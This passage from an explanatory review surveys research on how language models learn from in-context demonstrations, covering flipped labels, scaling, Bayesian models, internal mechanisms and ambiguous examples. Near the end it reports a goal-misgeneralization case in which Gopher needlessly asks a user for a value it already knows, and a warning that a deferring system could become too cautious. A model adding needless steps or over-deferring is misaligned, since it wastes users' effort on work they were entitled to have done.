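Liu's other figures are more useful. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the flipped label on 52.6% of film review sentences and 51.6% of longer film reviews. On the sentences, this share was 13% after one demonstration, 24% after two and 31% after four, so it was still rising when the experiment stopped at eight. The 13% may not show any learning of the mapping, since in his tests with identical labels, models sometimes just copied the only label in the prompt.

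The table shows the results of the formula from the start of this section for all eight models, using the film review sentences and eight demonstrations. The last column gives the estimated share of items on which each model followed the flipped mapping. This estimate assumes that flipping the labels did not affect the model's judgment of sentiment.

| Model | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Estimated share following the flip |
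|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
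| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |

The pretrained Llama model fell well below 50%. None of the GPT-3 models did so on average in Wei and Zhou's tests, although the largest has more than twenty times as many parameters. The comparison is loose, because it sets one dataset against an average of six, but it suggests that advances in training can matter as much as size. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model followed the flipped labels less often, which is consistent with Wei and Zhou's results. Size had no consistent effect among the Llama and Gemma models, since the larger of the two instruction-tuned Llama models did better than the smaller, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 1-billion version.

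A task with more labels better supports Krishna Kumar's conclusion. He shifted each of four news-topic labels along by one, so that sports stories, for example, were labelled "business". After eight demonstrations, about two per topic, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%. About a third of its answers matched neither, so the demonstrations had disrupted the ordinary mapping without establishing the new one.

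His prompts were also harder to follow than Wei and Zhou's because they kept an ordinary instruction, such as to classify each review's sentiment. To give the flipped label, a model had to go against both that instruction and the ordinary meaning of the labels.

Low accuracy with flipped demonstrations also doesn't prove that a model has overridden the labels' ordinary meaning. On hate speech, the pretrained Llama scored 34.6% with flipped demonstrations, but it had scored only 40.5% with no demonstrations, so the flipped labels can explain little of its low accuracy.

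Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion from Krishna Kumar. They tested three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, each with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. State-space models carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. On 16 datasets, the researchers consistently replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, in both the demonstrations and the answer key. All seven models improved with more demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they can all learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt.

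Wang and colleagues found a small improvement in macro-F1, a version of the F1 score that gives every class equal weight. Scores on the flipped task rose from 34–39 with no demonstrations to 41–47 with 32 demonstrations.

The models also had little prior preference for the true answers to override. With no demonstrations, they scored about as well on the flipped answers as on the true ones, or better. The 1-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 38.5 on flipped answers and 27.7 on true ones. With 32 demonstrations, six of the seven models did better on the flipped task than on the normal one, probably because something about the datasets or the scoring favoured the flipped version. The results show that small models can pick up a weak association from a prompt, but they could still fail to displace a strong one.

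### Does the ability appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, often with a sharp jump between the two. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps can come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if five tokens in a row are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%. Most of that rise comes near the end, so the ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model has been improving steadily.

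Accuracy on the flipped-label test depends on a threshold, because it records only which of two labels is more probable. If four models of increasing size gave the flipped label probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 on every item, the first two would always choose the ordinary label and the last two would always choose the flipped one. Accuracy, scored against the flipped labels, would be 0% for the first two models and 100% for the last two. Real items vary in difficulty, which makes the change less abrupt, but a gradual change in probabilities can still look like a new ability.

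Some later evidence goes against Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice exams, and still found a tipping point once the pretraining loss had fallen far enough. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from many random starting points to add numbers, and the results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. A jump between two model sizes may therefore reflect a change in the odds of landing in the better cluster. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps persist in some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, after the metric changes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes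 that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

Flipped labels need their own continuous measurement, which Gao and Gao (2026) provide in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* for pretrained Qwen3 models of four sizes. Each prompt contained 12 demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish. They measured the margin, the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally likely, and at a margin of 1 the label that fits the demonstrations is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

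Gao and Gao used each prompt once with normal labels and once with flipped labels, which let them separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the words' meanings. The first is half the sum of the two margins, and the second is half the difference.

| Qwen3 size | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part following demonstrations | Part following word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
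| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The influence of word meaning more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, so larger models do have stronger priors, as Wei and Zhou supposed. But the influence of the demonstrations grows faster and overtakes it. In the smallest model the two nearly cancel out. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because a model with no grasp of the task would also score near 50%.

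On this measure, the tendency to follow flipped labels increases with each step up in model size, and nothing suggests an ability that appears only above a certain size. The increase is uneven, with more than half of it coming between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The margin for the 1.7-billion model is too close to zero to tell whether it is positive or negative. Testing four sizes cannot rule out a sharper change somewhere, and the largest model tested is far smaller than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Models begin to favor the flipped labels at a much smaller size than Wei and Zhou's results would suggest, perhaps because the distinctions are easy and the models are newer.

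Gao and Gao also tested the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model. They had predicted that tuning would strengthen the influence of word meaning without changing that of the demonstrations. Instead, both grew to about two and a half times their earlier values, reaching 6.75 for word meaning and 7.30 for the demonstrations. The demonstrations remained slightly stronger, so instruction tuning barely changed the balance in this model, whereas in Flan-PaLM it had shifted the balance towards the words' ordinary meanings.

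## Why would size change the weight a model gives to examples?

Gao and Gao's results show that demonstrations have more influence on larger models, but not why. A larger model might pick up on more features of a prompt, including some unrelated to the task. Shi, Wei and colleagues develop this idea in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, using networks simple enough to solve exactly.

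### More features and more noise

Their first network predicts numbers. Each input x is a list of numbers, and its label y is a weighted sum of them, with new weights for each task. The prompt contains several inputs with their labels and then one more input, the query, whose label the network has to predict. The network has one layer with a single attention head, and its prediction is

prediction = (average of y × x over the examples)ᵀ U (query)

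The average measures how strongly each part of the input is associated with the label in this prompt. Pretraining sets the matrix U, whose rank, r, is the number of independent input directions the network can use. Shi and colleagues treat r as the network's size.

Inputs vary more along some directions than others. Let λ_i be the variance along direction i, tr(D) the sum of all the variances, and N the number of examples in a pretraining prompt. The best network of rank r gives direction i the weight

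v_i = N / ((N + 1)λ_i + tr(D))

for the r directions with the most variance, and zero for the rest.

Suppose N is 10 and there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. Their weights are 10/49, or about 0.20, and 10/16, or about 0.63. The second weight is larger only because it compensates for the smaller variance. Multiplying each weight by its variance gives the share of the true relationship that the network recovers on average, which is 82% for the first direction and 63% for the second. A rank-2 network uses both directions, but a rank-1 network keeps only the first, because losing it would raise the pretraining error about five times as much as losing the second.

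The extra direction adds noise to the prediction because a prompt holds only a few examples. Even a direction that is irrelevant to the task can correlate with the labels by chance, and errors in the labels add to these chance patterns. The rank-2 network uses these patterns, while the rank-1 network cannot. The table applies the general error formula from Shi and colleagues to this example, with 16 demonstrations and a true weight of 1 on each direction that matters.

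| Task | Variance of label noise | Mean squared error, rank 1 | Mean squared error, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the first direction only | 0 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Depends on the first direction only | 4 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Depends on both directions | 0 | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Depends on both directions | 4 | 1.68 | 1.06 |

The larger network does worse when the task needs only the first direction, and label noise doubles its disadvantage, but it does much better when the task needs both directions. On this theory, being able to do more tasks also makes a larger model more sensitive to noise.

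A second, more complicated network shows the same trade-off. Its size is the number of attention heads. Each input is a set of features that are present or absent, and the label depends on whether two of them match. Most pretraining tasks use a small set of important features. With eight features, two of them important, the best four-head network is part of the best eight-head network. The four-head network handles only the important pair and takes in half as much irrelevant noise as the eight-head network.

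Shi and colleagues note that the gap in robustness appears only if both the pretraining data and the prompt are noisy. If they are right, large models trained on cleaner data should be no easier to distract than small ones.

In their experiments with Llama models, the larger ones were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. They also added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured attention in the last layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the added sentence. This result fits the theory, but the test compared only two models, and attention to a sentence does not show that it affected the answer.

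The theory only partly accounts for the result it was meant to explain. It can explain why a mixture of right and wrong labels disturbs larger models more, but not why larger models adopt a fully reversed mapping when smaller ones don't. Shi and colleagues treat a rising share of flipped labels as rising noise, which is reasonable up to about half. When every label is flipped, though, the prompt consistently follows another rule, and neither of their networks shows any effect of size. In the first, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction at any rank. In the second, the heads come in pairs that exchange roles when all the labels reverse, so the small and large versions both keep their original answers.

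Rank is also a poor measure of the size of a real model. In the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the matrix in each attention head that corresponds to U has a rank of at most 128. The larger versions have more heads, more layers and longer internal vectors. The second network's size is measured by its number of heads, which is closer to how models grow, but it lacks the stack of layers in which a language model could form a concept such as sentiment.

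### Weaker priors or stronger evidence?

In the Bayesian account, a larger model could switch to flipped labels sooner because its prior against them is weaker or because each example counts for more. Arora and colleagues turned the account into a formula that they could fit to a model's behaviour. After n examples of a task, the expected probability of the next example is

P(next) = (ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)) / (ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn))

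Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task and P⁺ is the probability that this task gives to each example. ρ⁻ and P⁻ are the same quantities for the alternatives, and K is the efficiency coefficient described earlier. The log odds in favour of the demonstrated task are therefore

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn log(P⁺/P⁻)

Size could affect the prior, the efficiency, or the gap between P⁺ and P⁻, which reflects how well the model tells the tasks apart.

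Arora and colleagues looked for such effects in small transformers with 1 to 16 layers, which they trained on artificial text from five equally common sources. Models with fewer than three layers did not learn from examples. In the others, the fitted priors were roughly equal, which is correct for equally common sources. Efficiency tended to rise with the length of each example, particularly in the larger models, so the larger models apparently learned more from the same long example. This suggests that size affects the weight of evidence rather than the prior, though the largest model had only 114 million parameters.

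Their comparison also shows that a lack of training can easily be mistaken for an effect of size. Xie and colleagues had trained models of different depths for the same number of steps. Arora and colleagues found that this left the smallest models undertrained, which made the differences between sizes look bigger than they were, so they gave every model about the same amount of computation instead. When they trained the models further on one of the five sources, the prior shifted abruptly towards that source, and the shift took more training in larger models.

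The formula is less informative for real models. Arora and colleagues fitted it to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formula's average normalized error was 0.163, while three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but does not prove it. A good fit therefore gives little reason to think that K or the priors correspond to anything separate inside the model.

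The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted has a similar form:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of examples, b is the prior log odds, γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The last term covers steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. The strength of the push is m, and a is its effect per unit. Without steering, the model switches tasks when N reaches

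N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 1%, so b is about −4.6, and suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The model then switches after about 21 examples. Either doubling γ or halving b to −2.3, a prior of about 9%, reduces this to about 5. The switching point depends only on the ratio of b to γ, so we cannot tell from it alone which of them differs between two models.

This ambiguity matters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which adopted personas after far fewer examples than the smaller models. The formula fitted the 70-billion and 8-billion models equally well, but Bigelow and colleagues do not say whether the larger model differed in its prior or in the weight it gave to evidence.

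Gao and Gao measured Qwen3's margins as differences in log probability, which are on the same scale as log odds. The pull of word meaning grew with model size, which means the prior against flipped labels became stronger, so a weaker prior cannot be the explanation, at least in this family. The measurements do not distinguish a higher K from a better ability to tell the two mappings apart.

### Choosing a known task and adjusting it

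In both formulas, examples only shift probability between fixed tasks. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, add a second effect. They assume that pretraining tasks come in clusters of similar tasks, and they derive the best possible predictor for such data. Examples change each cluster's probability, which amounts to retrieving a known task. They also move the predictor's estimate of the task within a cluster, which amounts to learning a new one. Under mild assumptions, retrieval has the larger effect when there are few examples, and learning does when there are many.

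For example, suppose each task multiplies its input by some number, and the multipliers seen in pretraining clustered around +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each cluster. The new task multiplies by 0.4. Suppose also that every input has size 1 and carries no information about the cluster, that the label noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that the multiplier implied by the examples averages exactly 0.4. After five examples, the predictor gives the +1 cluster a probability of about 0.97, but its estimate within that cluster has moved only from 1 to 0.90. After 100 examples, the estimate is 0.52, much closer to the true value.

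This explains why a model's error can rise over the first few examples and then fall. The early examples can lead the model to retrieve the wrong task, and later ones correct it. It also predicts that examples with wrong labels will help at first, by identifying the task, and then hurt performance as the model begins to fit those labels. Lin and Lee observed this later decline in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and they say earlier experiments missed it because they used too few examples. Pan and colleagues, for instance, used at most 32 demonstrations.

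This theory does not include model size, because it assumes a perfect predictor trained on unlimited data. Size could matter if larger models come closer to that ideal. They should then start to fit unusual labels after fewer examples, while smaller models keep retrieving the familiar task. This would fit the flipped-label results, but Lin and Lee do not derive it.

### What happens inside the network

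If the prior and the examples make separate contributions, they may be visible at different points in the network. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the point at which wrong labels take effect. They gave models demonstrations in which every class had the label of another class. After each layer, they applied the step that normally turns the last layer's output into words, which gave them a provisional answer.

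Correct and wrong demonstrations led to similar provisional answers in the early layers. The answers diverged in the middle layers, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. Over 14 datasets, GPT-J scored 37.4% with wrong labels. When Halawi and colleagues disabled everything after layer 16, that score rose to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels dropped by only 1.5 points. The early layers seem to supply much of the ordinary answer, and the later ones to bring in the labels from the prompt.

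Much of the later effect came from a few attention heads. When the prompt ends with a new vegetable, such a head attends to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and makes those labels more probable, even if they are wrong, such as "sport". Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, while disabling five random heads had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the five heads using a toy dataset, so the heads seem to work the same way across many tasks.

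Halawi and colleagues' results don't show that larger models have stronger heads of this kind. They found the late drop in accuracy in all 11 models they tested, including four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and saw no sign that size affected it. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels didn't grow steadily with size either. It was 12 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, 28 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 16 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though these models differ in more than size and GPT-2's prompts held fewer examples. The results identify a mechanism for following wrong labels but don't explain why larger models would follow them more.

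Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, suggests another way size could matter. Kim copied internal activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, using nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. In one test, the first prompt paired names with foods and the second paired names with sports. Copying activations from late layers shifted the answers towards foods in every trial. Transferring a particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball, worked only 62% of the time. Of the failures, 72.7% looked like copies of the most recent example, and none gave the answer the model would have preferred without demonstrations.

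If this holds more widely, prior knowledge interferes mainly by directing attention to the wrong example. A larger model might then follow examples better because it finds the relevant one more reliably, though Kim did not test this. The evidence that the kind of task and the particular pairing have separate mechanisms is also weaker than it looks, because the second test replaced the model's entire internal state at one layer, which could carry information about both.

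### Does identical labelling refute the Bayesian account?

Liu found a similar reversal inside models when all the demonstrations had the same label. With all eight demonstrations labelled "cat", the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's provisional answer for a description of a dog was right almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but never right by layer 14. With balanced labels, the later layers also lowered accuracy to 49%, about what guessing would give.

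To test whether attention in particular layers caused the failure, Liu took activations from three layers of Pythia-1B during a run with balanced labels and inserted them into the run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had with balanced labels. Inserting the outputs of four attention heads recovered 88% of the difference. But disabling the heads that seemed most responsible did not prevent the failure, so other parts of the network can apparently produce it too.

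These experiments provide little evidence about size. Accuracy dropped by 56 points in Pythia-1B and 86 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but the models come from different families, and Qwen3 started with higher accuracy. In a comparison within the Pythia family, every demonstration was labelled "dog" and the test items described cats. Accuracy was 0% at 70 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and 10% at 6.9 billion, so the demonstrations affected the largest model slightly less, if anything.

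Bayes' rule constrains how a model's final answer depends on the prompt, but not the order of the steps that produce it. A network could therefore follow Bayes' rule and still work out the ordinary answer first, then correct it to fit the labels in the examples. Liu disagrees, arguing that no Bayesian learner would work out the right answer and then discard it.

Identical labels can also be good evidence for a constant answer, as Liu acknowledges. With the 5% error rate assumed earlier, each description of a dog labelled "cat" multiplies the odds of the rule "always answer cat" by 19. Four of them multiply the odds by about 130,000, enough to overcome a very low prior. A description of a cat labelled "cat" fits both rules equally well and leaves the odds unchanged, so this reply works only if some demonstrations are mislabelled.

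The order of the examples, which also mattered in Kossen and colleagues' tests, is a harder problem for the Bayesian account. When Liu changed one of the eight demonstrations to a correct one and put it last, accuracy went from 0% to 100%. Putting the same demonstration first made no difference. The simple Bayesian formula ignores order. A Bayesian learner that assumed the task might change partway through a prompt would give recent examples more weight, but it would have to treat a change as extremely likely for one example to outweigh the seven before it.

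## Can larger models find the intended task when the examples fit several?

Ambiguous demonstrations fit more than one task but, unlike flipped labels, don't contradict what words ordinarily mean. Suppose a prompt gives the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" the label X. The X could stand for an animal or for an outdoor place. In the Bayesian account, this example has the same likelihood under both tasks, so it doesn't change their relative odds. A model can still find the intended task if its prior happens to favour that task, or if it makes good use of a later clue, such as the label for a duck in a museum.

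### Using later clues

Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiBench from sentences like the one about the duck. It has six classification tasks in three pairs. One pair concerns the subject (human or animal) and the place (indoors or outdoors), another concerns religious leaders and the gender of a pronoun, and the last concerns proper nouns and negation. Both features in a pair vary across the sentences, but only one determines the label, which is X or Y. Recognizing the layout or the set of allowed answers doesn't help a model on these tasks, although those cues seemed to account for much of the models' performance in Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels.

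In one test, each prompt contained an instruction and two labelled sentences that fitted two possible tasks. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" might be labelled X and "The director is in the museum" Y. The model then had to label "The hiker is in the meadow", which is X if the label depends on the place and Y if it depends on the subject. An informative instruction named the feature that determined the label, while an uninformative one said "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction, so chance variation is about two percentage points.

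With the uninformative instruction, the prompt did not show which task was intended. The deciding feature was random, so favoring one feature would raise accuracy on one task and lower it equally on the other. People and many of the models got about half the answers right, but people scored 100% when the deciding feature was negation. Only eight or nine people can have seen that task, but eight people would all guess correctly by chance only 1 time in 256, so people probably find negation especially noticeable. The models showed no such preference. A model would need to share such expectations to guess what people mean.

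With the informative instruction, people were perfect on all but one task. Two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Every other model did poorly, including the smaller feedback-trained models and two very large models without that training, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (davinci) and AI21's 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Jumbo. This is the best evidence that neither size nor feedback training is enough alone. But the instruction made the examples unnecessary. Someone told to write X for an outdoor place can label the sentence about the hiker without seeing the one about the hawk, so the test measures instruction following more than inference from ambiguous examples.

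The other test withheld the category and presented 20 sentences one at a time, giving the correct label after each guess. Since the two features varied independently, each sentence after the first had an even chance of distinguishing the two tasks. The examples therefore identify the task with probability 1/2 after two sentences, 7/8 after four and 31/32 after six. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with 96 people, 16 for each task, and with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and then makes no mistakes.

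| Model | Parameters | Further training | Accuracy over the 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Unpublished | Human feedback | Above people |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | None | About level with people |
| curie | 6.7 billion | None | About level with people |
| davinci | 175 billion | None | Below curie |
| text-curie-001 | Unpublished | Human feedback | Below curie |
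| T0++ | 11 billion | Task instructions | Near chance |

All the models fell well short of the ideal learner. The only models that beat people were large and trained with feedback, but two models without feedback training matched people, and one of them was small. Curie reliably did better than davinci, which has 26 times as many parameters. Jurassic-1 Jumbo and davinci performed differently despite being almost the same size. Feedback training lowered accuracy in the curie models but raised it a great deal in the davinci models. Even the smallest models were answering X or Y by the end, so trouble with the format doesn't explain the low scores.

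Tamkin and colleagues warn that the feedback-trained models may differ from the plain ones in size and training data, so we can't be sure that feedback caused the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002. They caution against calling the best models superhuman, since their participants are one sample of people and may have tired or lost concentration over 20 sentences.

A model could score well on AmbiBench by tracking the labels closely, without working out what a person wants, because the intended task is always the one that the labels follow. Text-davinci-002 was also the model that readily adopted flipped labels in Wei and Zhou's tests, which fits this explanation. After the 20 sentences, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded, particularly for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other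 four categories even though they were labelling the sentences well.

### Training on ambiguous examples

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002's advantage came from its training data. Some of the instructions in OpenAI's human-feedback data came with a few examples, and if some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model may have learned to use the examples to work out what they meant.

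They tested this by fine-tuning the plain davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts of 4 to 20 sentences each, drawn from four of the six tasks. They tested the model on the remaining pair of tasks, whose features it had not seen in fine-tuning, and repeated this for the other two pairs. In all three cases the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and over the first eight sentences it seemed to do better.

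A control experiment used the same kinds of sentences but varied only one feature in each prompt. For example, the subject might be a human or an animal, while the place was always indoors. Fine-tuning on these prompts brought no improvement, so practice with the format and labels was not enough. The model also needed training on cases in which two features competed.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred suitable prompts was enough to change davinci's behaviour, although the model still had 175 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against size as the main cause of a model's ability to find the intended task. Symbol tuning had a similar effect on how models handle flipped labels.

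Size could still affect how well fine-tuning works. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned only davinci, and a smaller model might need far more prompts to learn the same thing, or might not apply it to new features. It is also unclear how general davinci's learning was, because all six tasks have exactly two competing features and the same two labels. The model may have learned to look for a sentence that separates two candidates, but a real request, as Tamkin and colleagues note, may have any number of readings.

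### When nothing in the prompt settles the task

Users often supply a few examples and stop before reaching the one that would separate the possible tasks. The outcome then depends on the model's own preference. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured such preferences in davinci and text-davinci-002. In each prompt, two features predicted the labels of all 16 demonstrations equally well. Every positive review might be about a film, for instance, and every negative one about a restaurant. The labels were 1 and 0, so they gave no hint. The 1,200 test items were cases in which the features disagreed, such as a glowing restaurant review. For a feature h, the score was

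h-accuracy = share of test items on which the model's answer equals h(x)

The scores for the two features add up to 100%, and 50% for each means that the model has no preference.

Each pair combined the dataset's standard feature, such as sentiment, with an alternative, such as topic, length or final punctuation. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative. Neither had a clear preference between the toxicity of online comments and features such as the religion or gender mentioned in them. The models differed on harder tasks. When the standard feature was whether one sentence follows from another, davinci labeled 87.9% of test items by the alternative if it was the source of the text (government documents or fiction), and 69.5% if it was word overlap. Text-davinci-002 mostly used the standard feature with all five alternatives.

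Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. This would make it better at guessing what dataset creators want. That is probably close to what most users want, but a user may sometimes want something else, such as sorting texts by source.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other. The table gives the average percentage of test items on which the model followed the target feature. The figures for the standard feature leave out the sentiment tasks, where there was almost no room for improvement.

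| Change to the prompt | davinci, towards standard | text-davinci-002, towards standard | davinci, towards alternative | text-davinci-002, towards alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction naming the feature | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation after each demonstration | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
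| Half the demonstrations fit only the target | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions hardly affected davinci but worked well on text-davinci-002. The most surprising result is in the last row, where text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature only about half the time, even though eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the standard one. With the 5% error rate assumed earlier, eight such demonstrations should multiply the odds of the alternative by about 17 billion, or by about 110 if each had only a fifth of its weight. Either the prior against some of these features is extremely strong, or the model makes very little use of the evidence for them.

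Results also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the names of the sources as labels raised text-davinci-002's use of the source from 28.7% to 95.5%, but using "short" and "long" as labels lowered its use of length from 27.3% to 22.8%. In general, the models were hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning. Text-davinci-002 had learned AmbiBench's categories quickly from examples, but those categories were based on meaning and had no strong competing feature.

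These results concern training rather than size. Si and colleagues left out smaller models because those models often did no better than guessing on the harder tasks, and the two models they used differ in pretraining data as well as instruction tuning. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question about grammar in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They tested whether examples lead a model to the structure of the task or to a superficial rule that works only on similar sentences, and found large differences among models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families.

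Such ambiguity can easily arise in ordinary work. Tamkin and colleagues, who created AmbiBench, imagined an employee who gives text-davinci-002 two examples of a command that creates online storage for a named person. By chance, both people have Japanese names and both commands place the storage in Japan. When the next person had a White American name, the model chose another region far more often than it did for Greek or Indian names. Adding one example with a name of the same origin nearly eliminated the problem. Tamkin and colleagues assume that the name should not affect the region, and most employers would presumably agree, but the two original examples don't rule out choosing the region by name. In a long command with many settings, the user might never notice the change.

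In Shah and colleagues' experiment, Gopher needlessly asked for the value of 6 because the examples had a similar gap. Every demonstration had two unknown variables. But the model handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. It seems to have learned to ask for whatever values were missing, and to ask at least once.

After the user confirmed that 6 was 6, the model correctly answered that 6 + 2 is 8. Because it could do the sum, Shah and colleagues classify the case as goal misgeneralization rather than a failure of arithmetic. A single demonstration with no unknowns would have distinguished the intended rule from the one the model followed. Shah and colleagues report only one model, so the case doesn't show whether larger models do better. It also doesn't show how common such failures are, because they designed the examples to produce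 one.

### Choosing the example that would settle the task

Adding the missing demonstration is easy once someone knows what it is. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data to mitigate goal misgeneralization, but point out that developers will struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that matters. It would help if the model could identify what its examples leave out.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, studied this in image and text classifiers. They fine-tuned the classifiers and did not use prompts, so the results apply only indirectly to in-context learning. Suppose a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles. It can't know whether to sort by colour or by shape, and the label of a blue square would decide the matter. In active learning, the model looks through a pool of unlabelled items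 and a person labels those with the highest score:

a(x) = −max p(label | x)

The score is highest when even the model's favourite label has a low probability. Training then continues with the new labels included.

One test used photographs of land birds and water birds. In training, 95% of the birds of each kind appeared against the matching background, so a model could do well by looking for water instead of the bird. In the test photographs, the backgrounds matched only half the time. Labelling the items with the highest scores raised average accuracy by 11 points compared with labelling random ones, and it reached random labelling's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. The model had selected many more mismatched photographs than expected by chance, although it was given no indication that backgrounds mattered. On three other datasets, random labelling needed only 1.3 to 1.8 times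 as many labels. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and some did worse.

Pretraining may help because it makes the relevant features easier to separate. A linear classifier identified both the bird type and the background type much more accurately from a pretrained model's internal activations than from an untrained model's. A model that represents the two features separately can detect when they conflict.

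The study's only comparison of sizes was between two image models with the same pretraining data but different depths, and active learning worked equally well in both. A third model, pretrained on fewer images, did no better on wildlife photographs with active learning than with labels for randomly chosen images. The amount of pretraining data therefore seemed to matter more than the number of parameters, although three models are too few to establish a trend. *Plex* (2022) also found that pretrained image models needed roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels when people labelled the most uncertain items. However, on two standard image datasets, active learning worked better after pretraining on the smaller of two collections.

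In a conversation, the equivalent would be to ask the user a clarifying question. Shah and colleagues mention a related approach, in which a system keeps every rule that fits its training and defers to people when the rules disagree. They warn that requiring all the rules to agree could make the system too cautious.

### Newer tests

Small models can now resolve some kinds of ambiguity from examples very well. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on prompts with ten demonstrations, seven of which fitted more than one task. The model still performed the intended task with 95% accuracy.

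The three clear demonstrations supplied the decisive information. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers replaced the activations passing from these demonstrations to the final answer with activations from a fully ambiguous prompt. Doing the same to the ambiguous demonstrations caused no significant drop. Surprisingly, accuracy also fell sharply when the replacements for the clear demonstrations came from a prompt in which every demonstration was clear. The model apparently processes a clear demonstration differently when it appears alongside ambiguous ones.

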